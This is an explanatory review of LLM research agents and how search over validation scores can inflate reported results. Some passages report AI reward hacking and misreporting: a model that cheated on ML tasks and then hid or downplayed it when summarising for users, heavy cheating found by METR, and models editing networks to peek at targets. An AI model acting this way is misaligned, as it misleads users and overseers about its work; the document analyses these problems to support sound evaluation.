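# Idea search guided by experiments in LLM research agents, and overfitting to validation scores

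## Research agents and the scores that guide them

A research agent is a system, built on a large language model (LLM), that carries out machine-learning experiments on its own. It proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the score to decide what to try next. Older tools for automated machine learning mostly searched over the settings of a model that people had already designed. A research agent works on whole programs, so it can change the data preparation, the type of model, the training procedure, or all three at once.

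Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, divide such a system into the LLM, which reads and writes text, and an outer loop (usually called a scaffold) that prompts it, runs its code and passes back the output. Their example is a task from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, in which the agent must sort online comments by the kind of toxic language in them. The agent first decides to train an existing model further on the comments. The code crashes, and the agent repairs it. Once the program runs, the agent looks at the result and writes improved versions.

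Each such program, together with the idea behind it, is a candidate. The number of candidates an agent can try depends on how long each experiment takes. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) let AIDE, an agent built for Kaggle competitions, produce up to 500 in 24 hours. When a single training run takes hours, an agent that waits for each experiment to finish can try roughly one to twenty candidates a day, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole process as a search through possible programs, guided by the score.

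The simplest alternative is single-shot generation, in which the model writes one solution without seeing any experimental result. Best-of-N repeats this N times independently and keeps the solution with the best score, so the scores affect only the final choice and not how later candidates are written. Hambardzumyan and colleagues built a baseline of this type for their agent, AIRA2. Eight workers write and submit solutions, and after every submission a worker starts again with no memory of what it tried. Comparing the full loop with best-of-N on the same budget shows how much learning from results adds beyond having more tries.

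A related figure, pass@k, is easy to misread as best-of-N. It estimates how often at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent makes n attempts at a competition and c of them succeed, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) counts the ways to pick k attempts out of n. Chan and colleagues found that AIDE, running on OpenAI's model o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% with eight. But pass@k credits the agent with the medal whichever attempt earned it. An agent that must hand in a single solution has to pick one, with only its own scores to go by. (Each "attempt" here was also a full search lasting up to a day, so the doubling measures the value of repeating the search.)

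### Why the agent sees only a proxy

Machine-learning models learn from examples with known answers, called labels. A model can partly memorise these examples, and its score on them is then a poor guide to its performance on new ones. So researchers divide the data. The model learns from the training set, and scores on the validation set guide the search. Some designs also keep back a selection set, which is used only to choose the final candidate. Researchers use the test set, also called held-out data, only to measure the result.

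AIRA2 uses 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for selection, and the benchmark supplies a separate test set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues call the validation set the "search" set and use "val" for the selection set. AIDE has no selection set. Toledo and colleagues describe it as relying on five-fold cross-validation, in which the program splits its training data into five parts, trains five times with a different part left out each time, and averages the scores on the parts left out. AIDE uses that average both to guide the search and to choose the final program.

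In practice, an agent can't be given the score that matters. A hospital, for example, wants a model that works on next year's patients, who have no labels yet. Competitions imitate this by keeping the test labels secret. Kaggle often lets entrants submit up to five times a day to a public leaderboard, which returns a score, while a private leaderboard shows how they did on other data. Chan and colleagues found that entries sometimes overfit the public leaderboard because entrants had tuned them to its data, and so compared agents with the private one. They also gave agents a tool that checks a submission's format but returns no score. The agent therefore has to estimate its score from the training data. Toledo and colleagues call the difference between that estimate and the test result the generalization gap.

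Problems can arise even when everyone behaves well. Suppose an agent writes three programs that classify X-ray images as healthy or diseased, and scores each on the same 200 validation images. Someone else later runs all three on 5,000 test images.

| Candidate | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.0% (170 of 200) | 86.0% | −1.0 points |
| B | 87.0% (174 of 200) | 84.6% | +2.4 points |
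| C | 83.0% (166 of 200) | 84.4% | −1.4 points |

The agent submits B and reports 87.0% accuracy, 2.4 points above B's test accuracy. A would have been the better choice by 1.4 points. With 200 images, an accuracy near 85% has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 2.5 points, so a lead of four images is little evidence that B is better. The three validation scores average 85.0%, as do the three test scores. Only the winner's validation score is too high, because choosing the highest score favours candidates that were lucky on the validation set.

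The two losses in the example are separate, since an inflated report misleads the reader and a bad choice passes over a better candidate. A search can produce a heavily inflated report and still find something good. Chan and colleagues saw bad choices in real runs. They gave AIDE 100 hours per competition and graded its current "best" attempt every hour. The number of medals generally rose over time but sometimes fell, which they attributed to AIDE's imperfect way of picking its best attempt.

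### Three causes of an inflated score

Chance differences between finite samples caused the whole problem in the X-ray example. All candidates were scored on the same images with the same correct code. These differences occur with any validation set and shrink as the set grows. They affect a search both when the agent picks the best of many noisy scores (the winner's curse) and when it writes new candidates based on old scores from the same data (adaptive reuse). A lucky score can steer a whole line of later work.

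Inconsistent or faulty scoring is a different problem. Many agents write new scoring code for each candidate. One program may hold out a tenth of the data while another cross-validates on a different random split, so a weak candidate can win because it drew an easy split. Giving every candidate the same split removes this advantage without extra data, though the sampling error of that one split remains. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also report bugs. In some runs, the evaluation code returned a perfect validation score regardless of the data, and no correctly scored candidate could then overtake it. In others, the software that reads scores from a program's printed output missed or misread them.

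Evaluation exploits raise the score through a flaw in the scoring or access to its labels, without improving the model. The public code repository for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* lists several opportunities for them. In one competition, entrants predict whether a request for free pizza on an internet forum succeeded, but the data include a field with the giver's username, which reveals the answer. In a competition on locating smartphones, leftover log files make a perfect score trivial to achieve. An agent can benefit from the username field without intending to cheat, since any routine search for useful variables will find it.

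Other exploits are harder to excuse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (July 2026), the safety report published with the model, describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave models machine-learning tasks and told them to aim for impossibly good scores. In its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol often described its own strategy as cheating, then played this down or left it out when summarising the solution for the user. The evaluation group METR found so much cheating by the same model on a set of software tasks that it did not consider its measurement of the model's ability robust.

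The cause matters partly because a test set does not catch all of them. A validation score that was high by luck drops on fresh data, and a bug in the agent's own scoring code has no effect when someone else does the grading, so both leave a visible generalization gap. The pizza field, however, is also in the test data, so it raises the validation and test scores together. The gap stays close to zero even though the model is useless for making predictions before the pizza arrives. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a result is genuine unless someone has also checked how the agent got it.

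### MLE-bench and its metrics

Much of the evidence on research agents comes from MLE-bench, which Chan and colleagues at OpenAI assembled from 75 past Kaggle competitions. They began with 5,673 completed competitions, dropped those organised by Kaggle's users, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. The 75 cover images, text, audio, tables and more. The team estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of them (low complexity) and in two to ten hours for 38 (medium), but would need more than ten hours for the other 15 (high), excluding the time to train models. Seven further competitions are for developing agents.

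Kaggle often keeps its test labels secret after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually 10%. In the standard set-up, an agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU). The team recommends at least three runs per competition because results vary so much. The agent must train a model to make its predictions and may not look up other people's solutions, but an LLM may have read about the winning entries during its own training. To test for this, Chan and colleagues disguised the competition descriptions. AIDE with GPT-4o did about as well, with a medal rate of 8.4% compared with 8.5% on the original descriptions, though they don't guarantee the same for later models.

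Running all 75 competitions is expensive, so many studies use a subset:

- MLE-bench Lite consists of the 22 low-complexity competitions.
- MLE-bench-30, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues used, has 5 low, 20 medium and 5 high. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) describes its set of 30 as the most interesting and diverse of the competitions under 50 gigabytes and under ten hours.
- Some teams make their own selection. The agent in *EurekAgent* (2026) ran once on each of seven Lite competitions and reached a medal rate of 85.71%. That is six out of seven, and one medal fewer would have made it 71.4%.

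OpenAI has since changed the benchmark for its own use. The GPT-5.6 system card describes MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems, some of them new from 2025 and 2026. Agents may make up to three submissions that reveal the test score, so the test data also guide the search slightly. Results on the revised version are not directly comparable with older ones.

The benchmark's main metric is the medal rate, the percentage of attempts that earn at least a bronze medal when ranked against the human entrants on the private leaderboard. Bronze requires a place in the top 40% with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 with 250 to 999, and the top 10% with 1,000 or more. Audran-Reiss and colleagues note that the gap between the bronze threshold and the best score is frequently below 3%. The agents are also scored on different test data from the humans, so small chance differences in the split can decide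 whether an attempt earns a medal.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer percentile rank, which they define as

P = 100(N − R)/(N − 1),

where N is the number of entries on the leaderboard and R is the agent's place, counting the best as 1. First place gives 100 and last place gives 0. Take a competition with 1,001 entries. An agent in 100th place has a percentile rank of 90.1 and wins bronze; in 101st place it has 90.0 and wins nothing. The medal rate treats this tiny difference as success against failure, while the percentile rank moves by a tenth of a point. The reverse happens lower down. An agent that climbs from 951st place to 451st goes from 5 to 55 in percentile rank, and its medal rate does not change at all.

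The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. After 24 hours on MLE-bench-30, the stronger version of AIRA2 had a mean percentile rank of 81.5% and a medal rate of 72.2%, while CobraAgent had a mean percentile rank of 72.7% and a medal rate of 78.9%. CobraAgent won more medals but far fewer golds, 16.7% against AIRA2's 41.1%. AIRA2 ran on eight GPUs and CobraAgent on one, so neither ranking shows which design is better. Percentile rank can also exaggerate small differences on crowded leaderboards. OpenAI lists three Lite competitions in which the top and median scores barely differ. In these, a trivial change in accuracy can move an agent past hundreds of entrants.

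The best medal rate on the full benchmark was 16.9% in October 2024. By February 2026, the top entry on OpenAI's leaderboard had 77.8%, but OpenAI marks it as using leaked test labels. The best entries without that mark had 61.3%, though OpenAI relies on developers to disclose this. Models, hardware and scaffolds also changed over this period, so the rise does not show how much the experimental loop contributed. The medal rate also doesn't measure how much the agent's own reports were inflated. Medals are based on test data, so a misleading validation score tends to lower an agent's medal rate by making it choose badly. A user who has no test set sees only the inflated validation score.

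Two questions remain about any research agent. How much does it gain by learning from its experiments, compared with making a single attempt or many independent ones? And how much of its reported gain remains on data not used in the search?

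## How an agent decides what to try next

To learn from its experiments, a research agent needs rules for choosing new attempts based on earlier scores. Toledo and colleagues describe these rules as ways of growing a graph. Each node is a candidate, and an arrow runs from one candidate to another if the agent made the second by changing the first. The graph starts from a root, which can be an empty program. Five components determine how it grows, and AIDE makes a simple choice for each.

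| Component | Role | AIDE's version |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness function | Gives each candidate a number that estimates its quality | Mean score from five-fold cross-validation |
| Search policy (Toledo and colleagues call it the selection policy) | Picks the earlier candidate or candidates to build on | The best-scoring program, with detours to repair crashed ones |
| Operators | Turn the chosen candidates into a new one | Draft, debug and improve, plus a memory of past attempts |
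| Operator policy | Picks the operator to apply | A fixed rule |
| Stopping rule | Ends the search | A time limit or a maximum number of candidates |

Best-of-N fits the same description. Its search policy always returns to the root, so every candidate is a fresh draft. Single-shot generation stops after the first draft.

In the agents that Toledo and colleagues tested, every candidate program contains its own scoring code. The prompts tell the LLM to use five-fold cross-validation and to keep the evaluation consistent across ideas, but a program can depart from these instructions, which makes the fitness function less reliable. A second model, GPT-4o, then reads the program's printed output and extracts the validation score, a short summary and whether the run succeeded.

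### AIDE: improving the best program so far

AIDE leaves the writing of programs to the LLM and steers the search with a short piece of ordinary code. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, give this rule for each round:

1. If the search has fewer than the planned number of drafts, write a new program from scratch.
2. Otherwise, if a crashed program has repair attempts left, debug it.
3. Otherwise, improve the working program with the best validation score.

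AIDE runs the new program and stores it, with its score, as a child of the program it came from. When the rounds run out, AIDE returns the program with the highest score in the tree.

Suppose AIDE writes three drafts. The first scores 0.81, the second crashes and the third scores 0.84. AIDE fixes the second, which then scores 0.79, and starts improving the third. Switching to a different training algorithm raises the score to 0.86. The next change lowers it to 0.85, so AIDE drops that version and tries a different change to the 0.86 program. It will never return to the first draft, because it only improves the program with the highest score and 0.81 has already been beaten.

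This is a greedy search because it always works on the highest-scoring program so far. It wastes little effort on weak programs, but a lucky score can have a large effect on it. If the true performance of the 0.86 program is only 0.84, the change that scored 0.85 may have been a real improvement that AIDE discarded. Every attempted improvement starts from the lucky program until another program beats its inflated score.

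The operators are prompts with different instructions. A draft consists of a plan of three to five sentences and one complete Python program. When debugging, the LLM receives the error message and must repair the code while keeping the approach. When improving, it must make exactly one change, such as a new input variable or a different model architecture, so that a difference in score can be traced to that change. But when the change is smaller, random variation in the score can more easily hide its effect or be mistaken for an effect.

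AIDE also keeps a memory. An LLM can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and an agent that appends every log to one long conversation eventually fills it. Jiang and colleagues therefore give the LLM a summary of earlier designs, with their scores, settings and debugging hints, and a short preview of the data, with the number of rows and the column names. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) explains that part of this feedback comes from a second LLM, which reads the plan, code and output of each run and writes a report on it.

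AIDE uses validation scores to choose which program to improve and which to return. The scores also appear in its memory, where no fixed rule determines how the LLM uses them. If the LLM reads that one approach scored 0.86 and another 0.79, it may favor the first when it writes its next program. Even a fresh draft, which has no parent in the tree, can therefore be influenced by a score that was high by chance.

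### Monte Carlo tree search: giving other branches a chance

A greedy search can commit too early to one approach. Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play board games, sets aside some effort for branches that have had few attempts. The version built by Toledo and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** Start at the root and keep moving to the most promising child, until reaching a candidate that has no children.
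2. **Expansion.** Apply an operator to that candidate five times, which gives five children. If a child crashes, debug it, for at most ten attempts or twelve hours.
3. **Evaluation.** Run each child and read its validation score. (A game-playing program would often simulate the rest of the game at this stage. Here the validation score takes the place of the simulation.)
4. **Backup.** Pass each score up the tree and update the statistics of every ancestor.

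"Most promising" has an exact meaning. For a candidate v with parent u, the search computes

Q(v) + c·√(log N(u) / (N(v) + ε)).

N(v) is the number of scores from v and all its descendants, and Q(v) is the mean of those scores. N(u) is the same count for v's parent, u. The constant c sets the strength of the bonus for neglected branches; Toledo and colleagues normally used 0.25. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Competitions measure performance in different units, so the search first rescales all scores so that the lowest seen so far is 0 and the highest is 1.

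Take a parent with 26 visits and compare two of its children. The natural logarithm of 26 is about 3.26.

| Child | Mean score Q | Visits N | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 16 | 0.25 × √(3.26/16) = 0.113 | 0.913 |
| B | 0.75 | 6 | 0.25 × √(3.26/6) = 0.184 | 0.934 |

The search moves to B, although A has the higher mean. Suppose five new candidates in B's branch then average 0.60. B now has 11 visits and a mean of 0.68, and the parent has 31 visits. B's total drops to about 0.82 while A's is 0.92, so the search picks A next. With c = 0 there is no bonus, and the search would have picked A both times.

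Averaging gives some protection against luck, because weaker descendants pull down the mean of a branch that began with one lucky score. But it also gives a low mean to a branch with one excellent program and ten poor ones, even though the agent needs only one program to submit. The formula changes where the agent searches, but like AIDE, this agent returns the candidate with the highest validation score, so the final choice is as exposed to a lucky score as before.

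*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) raises a different objection to both greedy and Monte Carlo tree search. A candidate's score reflects the quality of both the idea and the code. If the LLM implements a good idea badly, the low score counts against the idea, and the search turns to other ideas. More visits to other branches do not solve this, because the agent would have to find out why the score was low.

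Other policies, such as beam search, lie between these two. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best candidates and extends all of them. It can pursue several approaches at once, but it still uses the validation score to choose which candidates to keep at each step. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (2026) compares beam search with greedy, tree and evolutionary search.

### Evolutionary search: many possible parents

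Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and picks parents from it at random, with better-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. It can create a new candidate by changing one parent's code or by combining parts of two parents, which is called crossover. Crossover lets an agent combine the data preparation from one program with the model from another, which a tree with one parent per node does not allow.

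In the first version from Toledo and colleagues, a candidate's chance of selection is proportional to its fitness, and new candidates replace the weakest members of the population. The chances therefore depend on how the scores are scaled. Suppose four programs have accuracies of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87. With the raw scores, the best has a 25.4% chance of selection and the worst has 24.6%. If the search rescales the scores so that 0.87 becomes 0 and 0.90 becomes 1, the best has a 50% chance and the worst has none.

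AIRA2 avoids the problem by using only the order of the scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues rank the population from best (1) to worst, and candidate i becomes the parent with probability

p(i) = (n − rᵢ + 1)^(1/T) / Σⱼ (n − rⱼ + 1)^(1/T),

where n is the size of the population, rᵢ is the candidate's rank and the sum runs over all candidates. The "temperature" T controls how strongly the search favours the leaders. Their experiments used T = 0.2, which raises each number to the fifth power. With four candidates, the weights add up to 1,300:

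| Rank | Weight at T = 0.2 | Chance at T = 0.2 | Chance at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 78.8% | 40% |
| 2 | 3⁵ = 243 | 18.7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2⁵ = 32 | 2.5% | 20% |
| 4 | 1⁵ = 1 | 0.08% | 10% |

In a population of four, AIRA2 picks the best candidate about 79% of the time, which is close to a greedy search. At the same temperature, selection is much less greedy in a large population. With 100 candidates, the best has a 5.8% chance of being picked, and the top ten together have about a 47% chance.

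Ranking also has a drawback, because a tiny lead counts as much as a huge one. In the X-ray example, luck put program B ahead of A by four images out of 200. If AIRA2's rule chose among just the three programs in that example, it would make B the parent 88% of the time and A, the better program, 12%. Because the selection is random, A still has a chance, whereas AIDE would work only on B.

As soon as one of AIRA2's eight workers is free, the coordinating program draws a parent from the results available, or two parents 15% of the time, and sends out the next job. Traditional evolutionary methods instead wait for a whole generation to finish before choosing new parents. In AIRA2, a slow training run therefore holds up only one GPU rather than all eight. AIRA2 uses validation scores to choose parents and a separate selection set to choose which candidate to submit.

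Similar methods are common outside Kaggle tasks. According to *FML-bench* (2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses an LLM to alter programs in several populations, called islands, which let different approaches develop side by side before one takes over. Newer systems change the search while it is running. *SHELDON* (2026) lists AdaEvolve, which adjusts how much it explores, and EvoX, which evolves its search strategy together with the solutions. Both are designed for tasks with an explicit numerical score, so in EvoX the scores can influence the search rules as well as the choice of parents.

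### Searching over ideas instead of programs

Kaggle agents mostly rewrite whole programs. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a search over ideas written in ordinary language, each with a short description of the code changes it needs. The agent works on two problems in language-model training. The first is to find a better way to train a small model from scratch in a fixed 25 minutes. The second is to improve GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, for teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems.

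Three pieces of software test the ideas:

- The **implementer** asks an LLM to turn each idea into a set of edits to the baseline code. It requests ten versions in parallel and lets the LLM revise any that do not fit the existing files, up to twice. The first version that fits goes forward.
- The **scheduler** collects the new code, works out what hardware the experiment needs and waits until it is available.
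- The **worker** runs the experiment on GPUs and uploads the score and the training logs. If the code crashes, it stops.

The search begins with a batch of new ideas, 80 for the first problem and 50 for the second. Each later batch mixes variants of earlier ideas with new ones. To write the variants, the LLM is given earlier ideas that beat the baseline and combines their strengths. To write the new ideas, it is given a random sample of all earlier ideas and has to propose something completely different. The second batch is half variants and half new ideas, and the share of new ideas gradually falls after that.

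This design passes on less from parent to child than AIDE does. AIDE gives the LLM the parent's program and asks for a change to it. Si and colleagues apply every idea to the original baseline code, so a variant inherits only what the descriptions of the earlier ideas contain. The descriptions show that the LLM picked up on what had worked. One proposal by Claude 4.5 Sonnet kept what it called the "proven" group size and learning rate and added a reward for varied answers. (It scored 19.2%, far below the baseline's 48.0%.)

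The search uses the validation score mainly to check whether an idea beats the baseline. On the mathematics problem, an idea that scores 48.5% can become the source of variants and one that scores 47.5% cannot, even if the difference is due to chance. The score is the highest validation accuracy that a run reaches at any point during training, so the search compares scores that are each already the best of several measurements. The training-from-scratch problem uses 1 divided by the validation loss instead, so a higher score is better there too.

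Crashes also affect the choice. An idea that the implementer can't turn into working code has no score above the baseline, so it cannot produce variants, however good it is. Si and colleagues found that complicated changes and ideas that needed extra software failed most often. The search therefore tends to favour ideas that are easy to program, as well as ideas that work well.

### What the LLM sees

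A score shows which candidate did better but not why, so most agents give the LLM more than the score. Toledo and colleagues' improvement prompt contains the parent's code, everything the program printed, a summary of earlier ideas and an overview of the data. Their debugging prompt contains the error message instead of the results and tells the LLM not to change the core idea.

AIDE's summary covers all previous designs, which can crowd the prompt and lead the LLM to repeat similar ideas. Toledo and colleagues therefore gave their AIRA agents a narrower memory. When the LLM improves a candidate, the prompt includes only the earlier attempts to improve that same candidate, and the LLM must propose something different. When it debugs, the prompt includes the whole chain of previous repairs, so that it doesn't undo a fix and then make it again.

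In AIRA, the complexity of the ideas requested in the prompts also rises with the number of attempts. The prompt specifies a minimal change when a candidate has fewer than two children, a moderate change when it has two or three, and an advanced change when it has five or more. The published rule does not cover four children. The validation score does not directly affect the requested complexity.

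### From fixed prompts to agents that work in many steps

With a fixed prompt, the LLM has to write a complete program without running any of it. If the program crashes, the outer loop must start a new debugging step. Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced the fixed prompts with ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning, running a command and reading the output. Such an agent can inspect the data, try a model on a small sample, fix an error and train again before it submits a candidate. It chooses these steps itself, so the designers no longer need a separate prompt for each kind of work.

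One AIRA2 run on a chemistry competition shows how the extra information can correct a misleading score. The agent added a second prediction task to the training of a good model, and the validation score got worse. AIDE would have returned to the earlier model. AIRA2's random selection picked the weaker version as a parent, and the agent noticed in the logs that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the model was still improving. It trained a larger model for longer and earned a bronze medal. A later crossover reused the data preparation from a much weaker candidate, and the result eventually earned gold. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose this run as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often such recoveries happen.

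Multi-step operators also make it harder to count how often scores influence the search. An agent may compare five models on its own split of the training data and submit only the best. The outer search then records one candidate, although the agent has already used validation results to choose among five. In AIRA2, the agent never sees the labels of the shared validation set, so it can't use them in these private comparisons. In a system without that separation, the number of recorded candidates can be far below the number of times a score influenced a decision.

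In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) ask whether the outer search is still necessary. They let a coding agent work on each candidate for up to six hours and write notes on its solution, and they varied the rule for choosing each candidate's parent. "Chain" always continues from the most recent candidate, whatever its score, though the agent can still read about earlier results in the notes. "Greedy" continues from the candidate with the best validation score. "UCB1" adds a bonus for candidates with few visits, much like the formula above, and best-of-N starts from scratch each time.

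Malena, the simplest system from Brilliantov and colleagues, has no outer search policy. One agent works in a single 24-hour session, and it receives a short prompt to continue whenever it stops. It can run several jobs in the background, check the remaining time and register any number of submissions. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* warns that a single line of work like this has trouble returning to an abandoned approach, because LLMs reason less well as code, logs and failed runs accumulate in their context. Brilliantov and colleagues reply that some models can now read a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once, and that a day of machine-learning work doesn't necessarily produce much text.

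With GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, Malena typically built one general program and then spent the rest of the day varying parts of it, while reusing its data splits and partly trained models. This resembles AIDE's series of small improvements, but the agent itself decides when to go on, go back or try something else. It uses its own validation scores in these decisions without following an explicit formula. A fixed rule applies only when time runs out, and it selects the registered submission with the best validation score reported by the agent as the agent's result.

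## Iterative search compared with single and independent attempts

A research agent that tries hundreds of candidates would usually beat a single attempt even if it learned nothing from them, so it is more informative to compare the agent with best-of-N on an equal budget. There are several ways to equalize the budgets, and the choice can change which method does better.

The simplest way to compare iterative search with independent attempts is to give both the same number of scored candidates. This works well if every experiment takes about the same GPU time. But one candidate may train for ten minutes and another for nine hours, so it may be fairer to give both methods the same total GPU time. Iterative search then also benefits from starting with code that already works, because it spends less time rebuilding.

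Neither rule covers the cost of the LLM. A search agent often reads earlier programs, scores and logs before it writes anything, while an independent attempt starts from a short prompt, so two methods can run the same experiments and one can still use several times as many tokens as the other. Waiting time differs too, because independent attempts can all run at once if there are enough GPUs, while a search has to wait for earlier results.

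The methods being compared should also use the same model, prompt and rule for choosing the final candidate. Otherwise, the effect of a better prompt, for example, can be mistaken for a benefit of iteration.

### Searching for better training methods

Si and colleagues ran their idea search with Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Each model proposed ideas and wrote the code for them. A search lasted ten batches and covered 500 ideas on the mathematics problem or 800 on training a small model from scratch.

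On the mathematics problem, Sonnet raised accuracy from the baseline's 48.0% to 69.4%. Standard GRPO limits how far one update can move the model, and it reweights answers because a slightly older version of the model wrote them. Sonnet found that a simpler rule without either feature worked better in this setting, then tuned details such as the learning rate. The best student in a Stanford course that assigned the same problem, with the same training time, reached 68.8%.

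Opus did best at training from scratch. Its best recipe combined changes to the network's architecture, tuned settings and a running average of the model's weights. Si and colleagues timed how long this recipe took to reach a validation loss of 3.28, the target in a public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun. It took 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline and about 2.1 for the best human entry in December 2025.

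Learning explains only part of this gain. Before the search, each model had written 50 independent ideas for each problem, and the best of Sonnet's 50 scored 60.4% on mathematics. Plain sampling thus accounts for 12.4 of the 21.4 points gained over the starting score of 48.0%. The other 9.0 points are not all due to learning either, because the search found its best idea in the third batch, after up to 150 ideas, and the best of 150 independent ideas would probably have beaten the best of 50. A single idea would have gained little or nothing on average. In Sonnet's search, ideas that only changed settings averaged 48.4%, and ideas that changed the algorithm averaged 45.0%.

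Si and colleagues matched the budgets of search and independent sampling only for training from scratch, with GPT-5. They compared the first three batches of the search with the best of 80, 160 and 240 independent ideas. The two were similar after 80 ideas, as expected, because the search had no results to learn from yet. At 160 and 240, the search was clearly ahead. Every working idea trains for 25 minutes, so equal numbers of ideas mean nearly equal GPU time. Token use was not equal, because the search fills part of its prompts with earlier ideas.

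This is good evidence that reading the results helped GPT-5 on this problem, but it covers only one model and one problem, with no reported repeats, so the usual size of the lead is unknown. Repeating this kind of experiment takes a lot of compute. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun, and each run used eight GPUs for up to eight days.

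*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the study's two lead authors, compares the result to a finding that making a model reason for longer on a single question worked better than taking a majority vote over many separate answers. Yang sees the same pattern in research ideas, where work that builds on earlier results beats parallel sampling. The analogy is plausible, but the thesis describes the same experiment and does not add a second test.

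The comparison also stops at 240 ideas, and not all of the searches kept improving. Sonnet reached 69.4% in its third batch and did no better in the next seven, which contained 350 ideas. GPT-5 also levelled off early. Only Opus clearly tended to improve with more batches, and its best recipe for training from scratch came in the last one. If a search stalls while independent sampling keeps producing better ideas, the search's lead at 240 ideas could shrink.

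### Was the winning score real?

The 69.4% is the peak validation score from one training run, and Sonnet's search picked the winning idea from 500. Si and colleagues do not report that idea's score on data the search had not used. Their appendix gives the leading ideas, the validation scores and some of the code. In their discussion, they acknowledge that the procedure does not test whether the ideas work on larger models or other datasets.

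By default, the code in the appendix evaluates on the file named as the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Because these scores guided the search, any problems the search used served as validation data and can no longer provide an independent check of the winner.

All the individual accuracies in the study are multiples of 0.2 points, which would fit a set of about 500 problems, though the study does not give the number. With 500 problems, an accuracy of 69% has a standard error of √(0.69 × 0.31 / 500), or 2.1 points. Sonnet's lead over the best student would then be three problems, far too few to show that its method is better. (The student's score came from a leaderboard for validation accuracy, so it may be inflated too.) The search's 21-point gain over the baseline is much less likely to be due to sampling error. Even among 500 equally good methods with independent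 errors, sampling error would typically raise the highest score by only about six points.

Si and colleagues trained the winning recipe again to time it, so a single lucky training run is unlikely to explain the 19.7-minute result. But they still measured success by validation loss, so the second run does not rule out that the recipe suits the validation data unusually well.

They also had to block evaluation exploits. During early development, models several times changed the network so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. The final evaluation makes the network predict one token at a time and uses fixed settings. For the mathematics problem, the validation code is in a separate file that the agent cannot open or change.

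### Training the model on its own results

The search changes what the LLM reads but not the LLM itself. Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the model that proposes the ideas, using Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model. The reward for each idea was based on its validation score, or was zero if the code failed, and training made ideas with high rewards more likely in the next round. Each round contained 256 ideas for mathematics or 128 for training from scratch.

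The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on mathematics, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on training from scratch. The reward of the best idea in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

The model increasingly proposed the same ideas. In the first round of training from scratch, 51 of the 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes: replacing one normalisation method with another, or averaging the model's weights over time. By the end, 119 of 128 were. These ideas rarely crash, so proposing them is an easy way to raise the average score, in which every crash counts as zero. The model also came to write less reasoning before each idea. In the early rounds, ideas with long reasoning had failed more often, perhaps because they were more complicated.

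Si and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding earlier results to the prompt, rewarding longer output and penalising repetition. None of these brought a clear gain. The average is the wrong target for research anyway. A researcher who keeps only the best idea would prefer a model that alternates between 60% and a crash to one that scores 50% every time, even though the steady model has the higher average.

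### Independent attempts at Kaggle competitions

The comparison by Hambardzumyan and colleagues is stronger in one important way, because they measured results on held-out data. They ran AIRA2 three times on each of the 30 competitions in MLE-bench-30, for 72 hours per run. Eight workers each had their own H200 GPU, and no program could run for more than nine hours. They used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, an older model than the one that produced AIRA2's best published results.

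Workers in AIRA2's best-of-N baseline made independent attempts, with no memory kept between submissions. The baseline and the search both chose their final candidate with the selection set. The ranks come from test data, so an inflated validation score could not put the search ahead.

| Mean percentile rank | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
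| Independent attempts, 8 GPUs | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Search, 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

With eight GPUs, the search's lead over independent attempts grew from 5.2 points at 3 hours to 7.8 at 24 and 10.8 at 72. Most of the later growth came from the independent attempts levelling off, as they gained only 1.2 points in the last 48 hours while the search gained 4.2. The search also had a higher medal rate at 72 hours, 61.1% compared with 47.1% for independent attempts.

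Each figure in the table has a standard error of 3.5 to 4 points. If the two eight-GPU versions were independent samples, the lead would be about 1.6 standard errors at 24 hours and about 2.2 at 72 hours. This calculation probably understates the evidence for a lead, because some competitions are harder than others for any agent, and that variation increases both standard errors without affecting the comparison within a competition.

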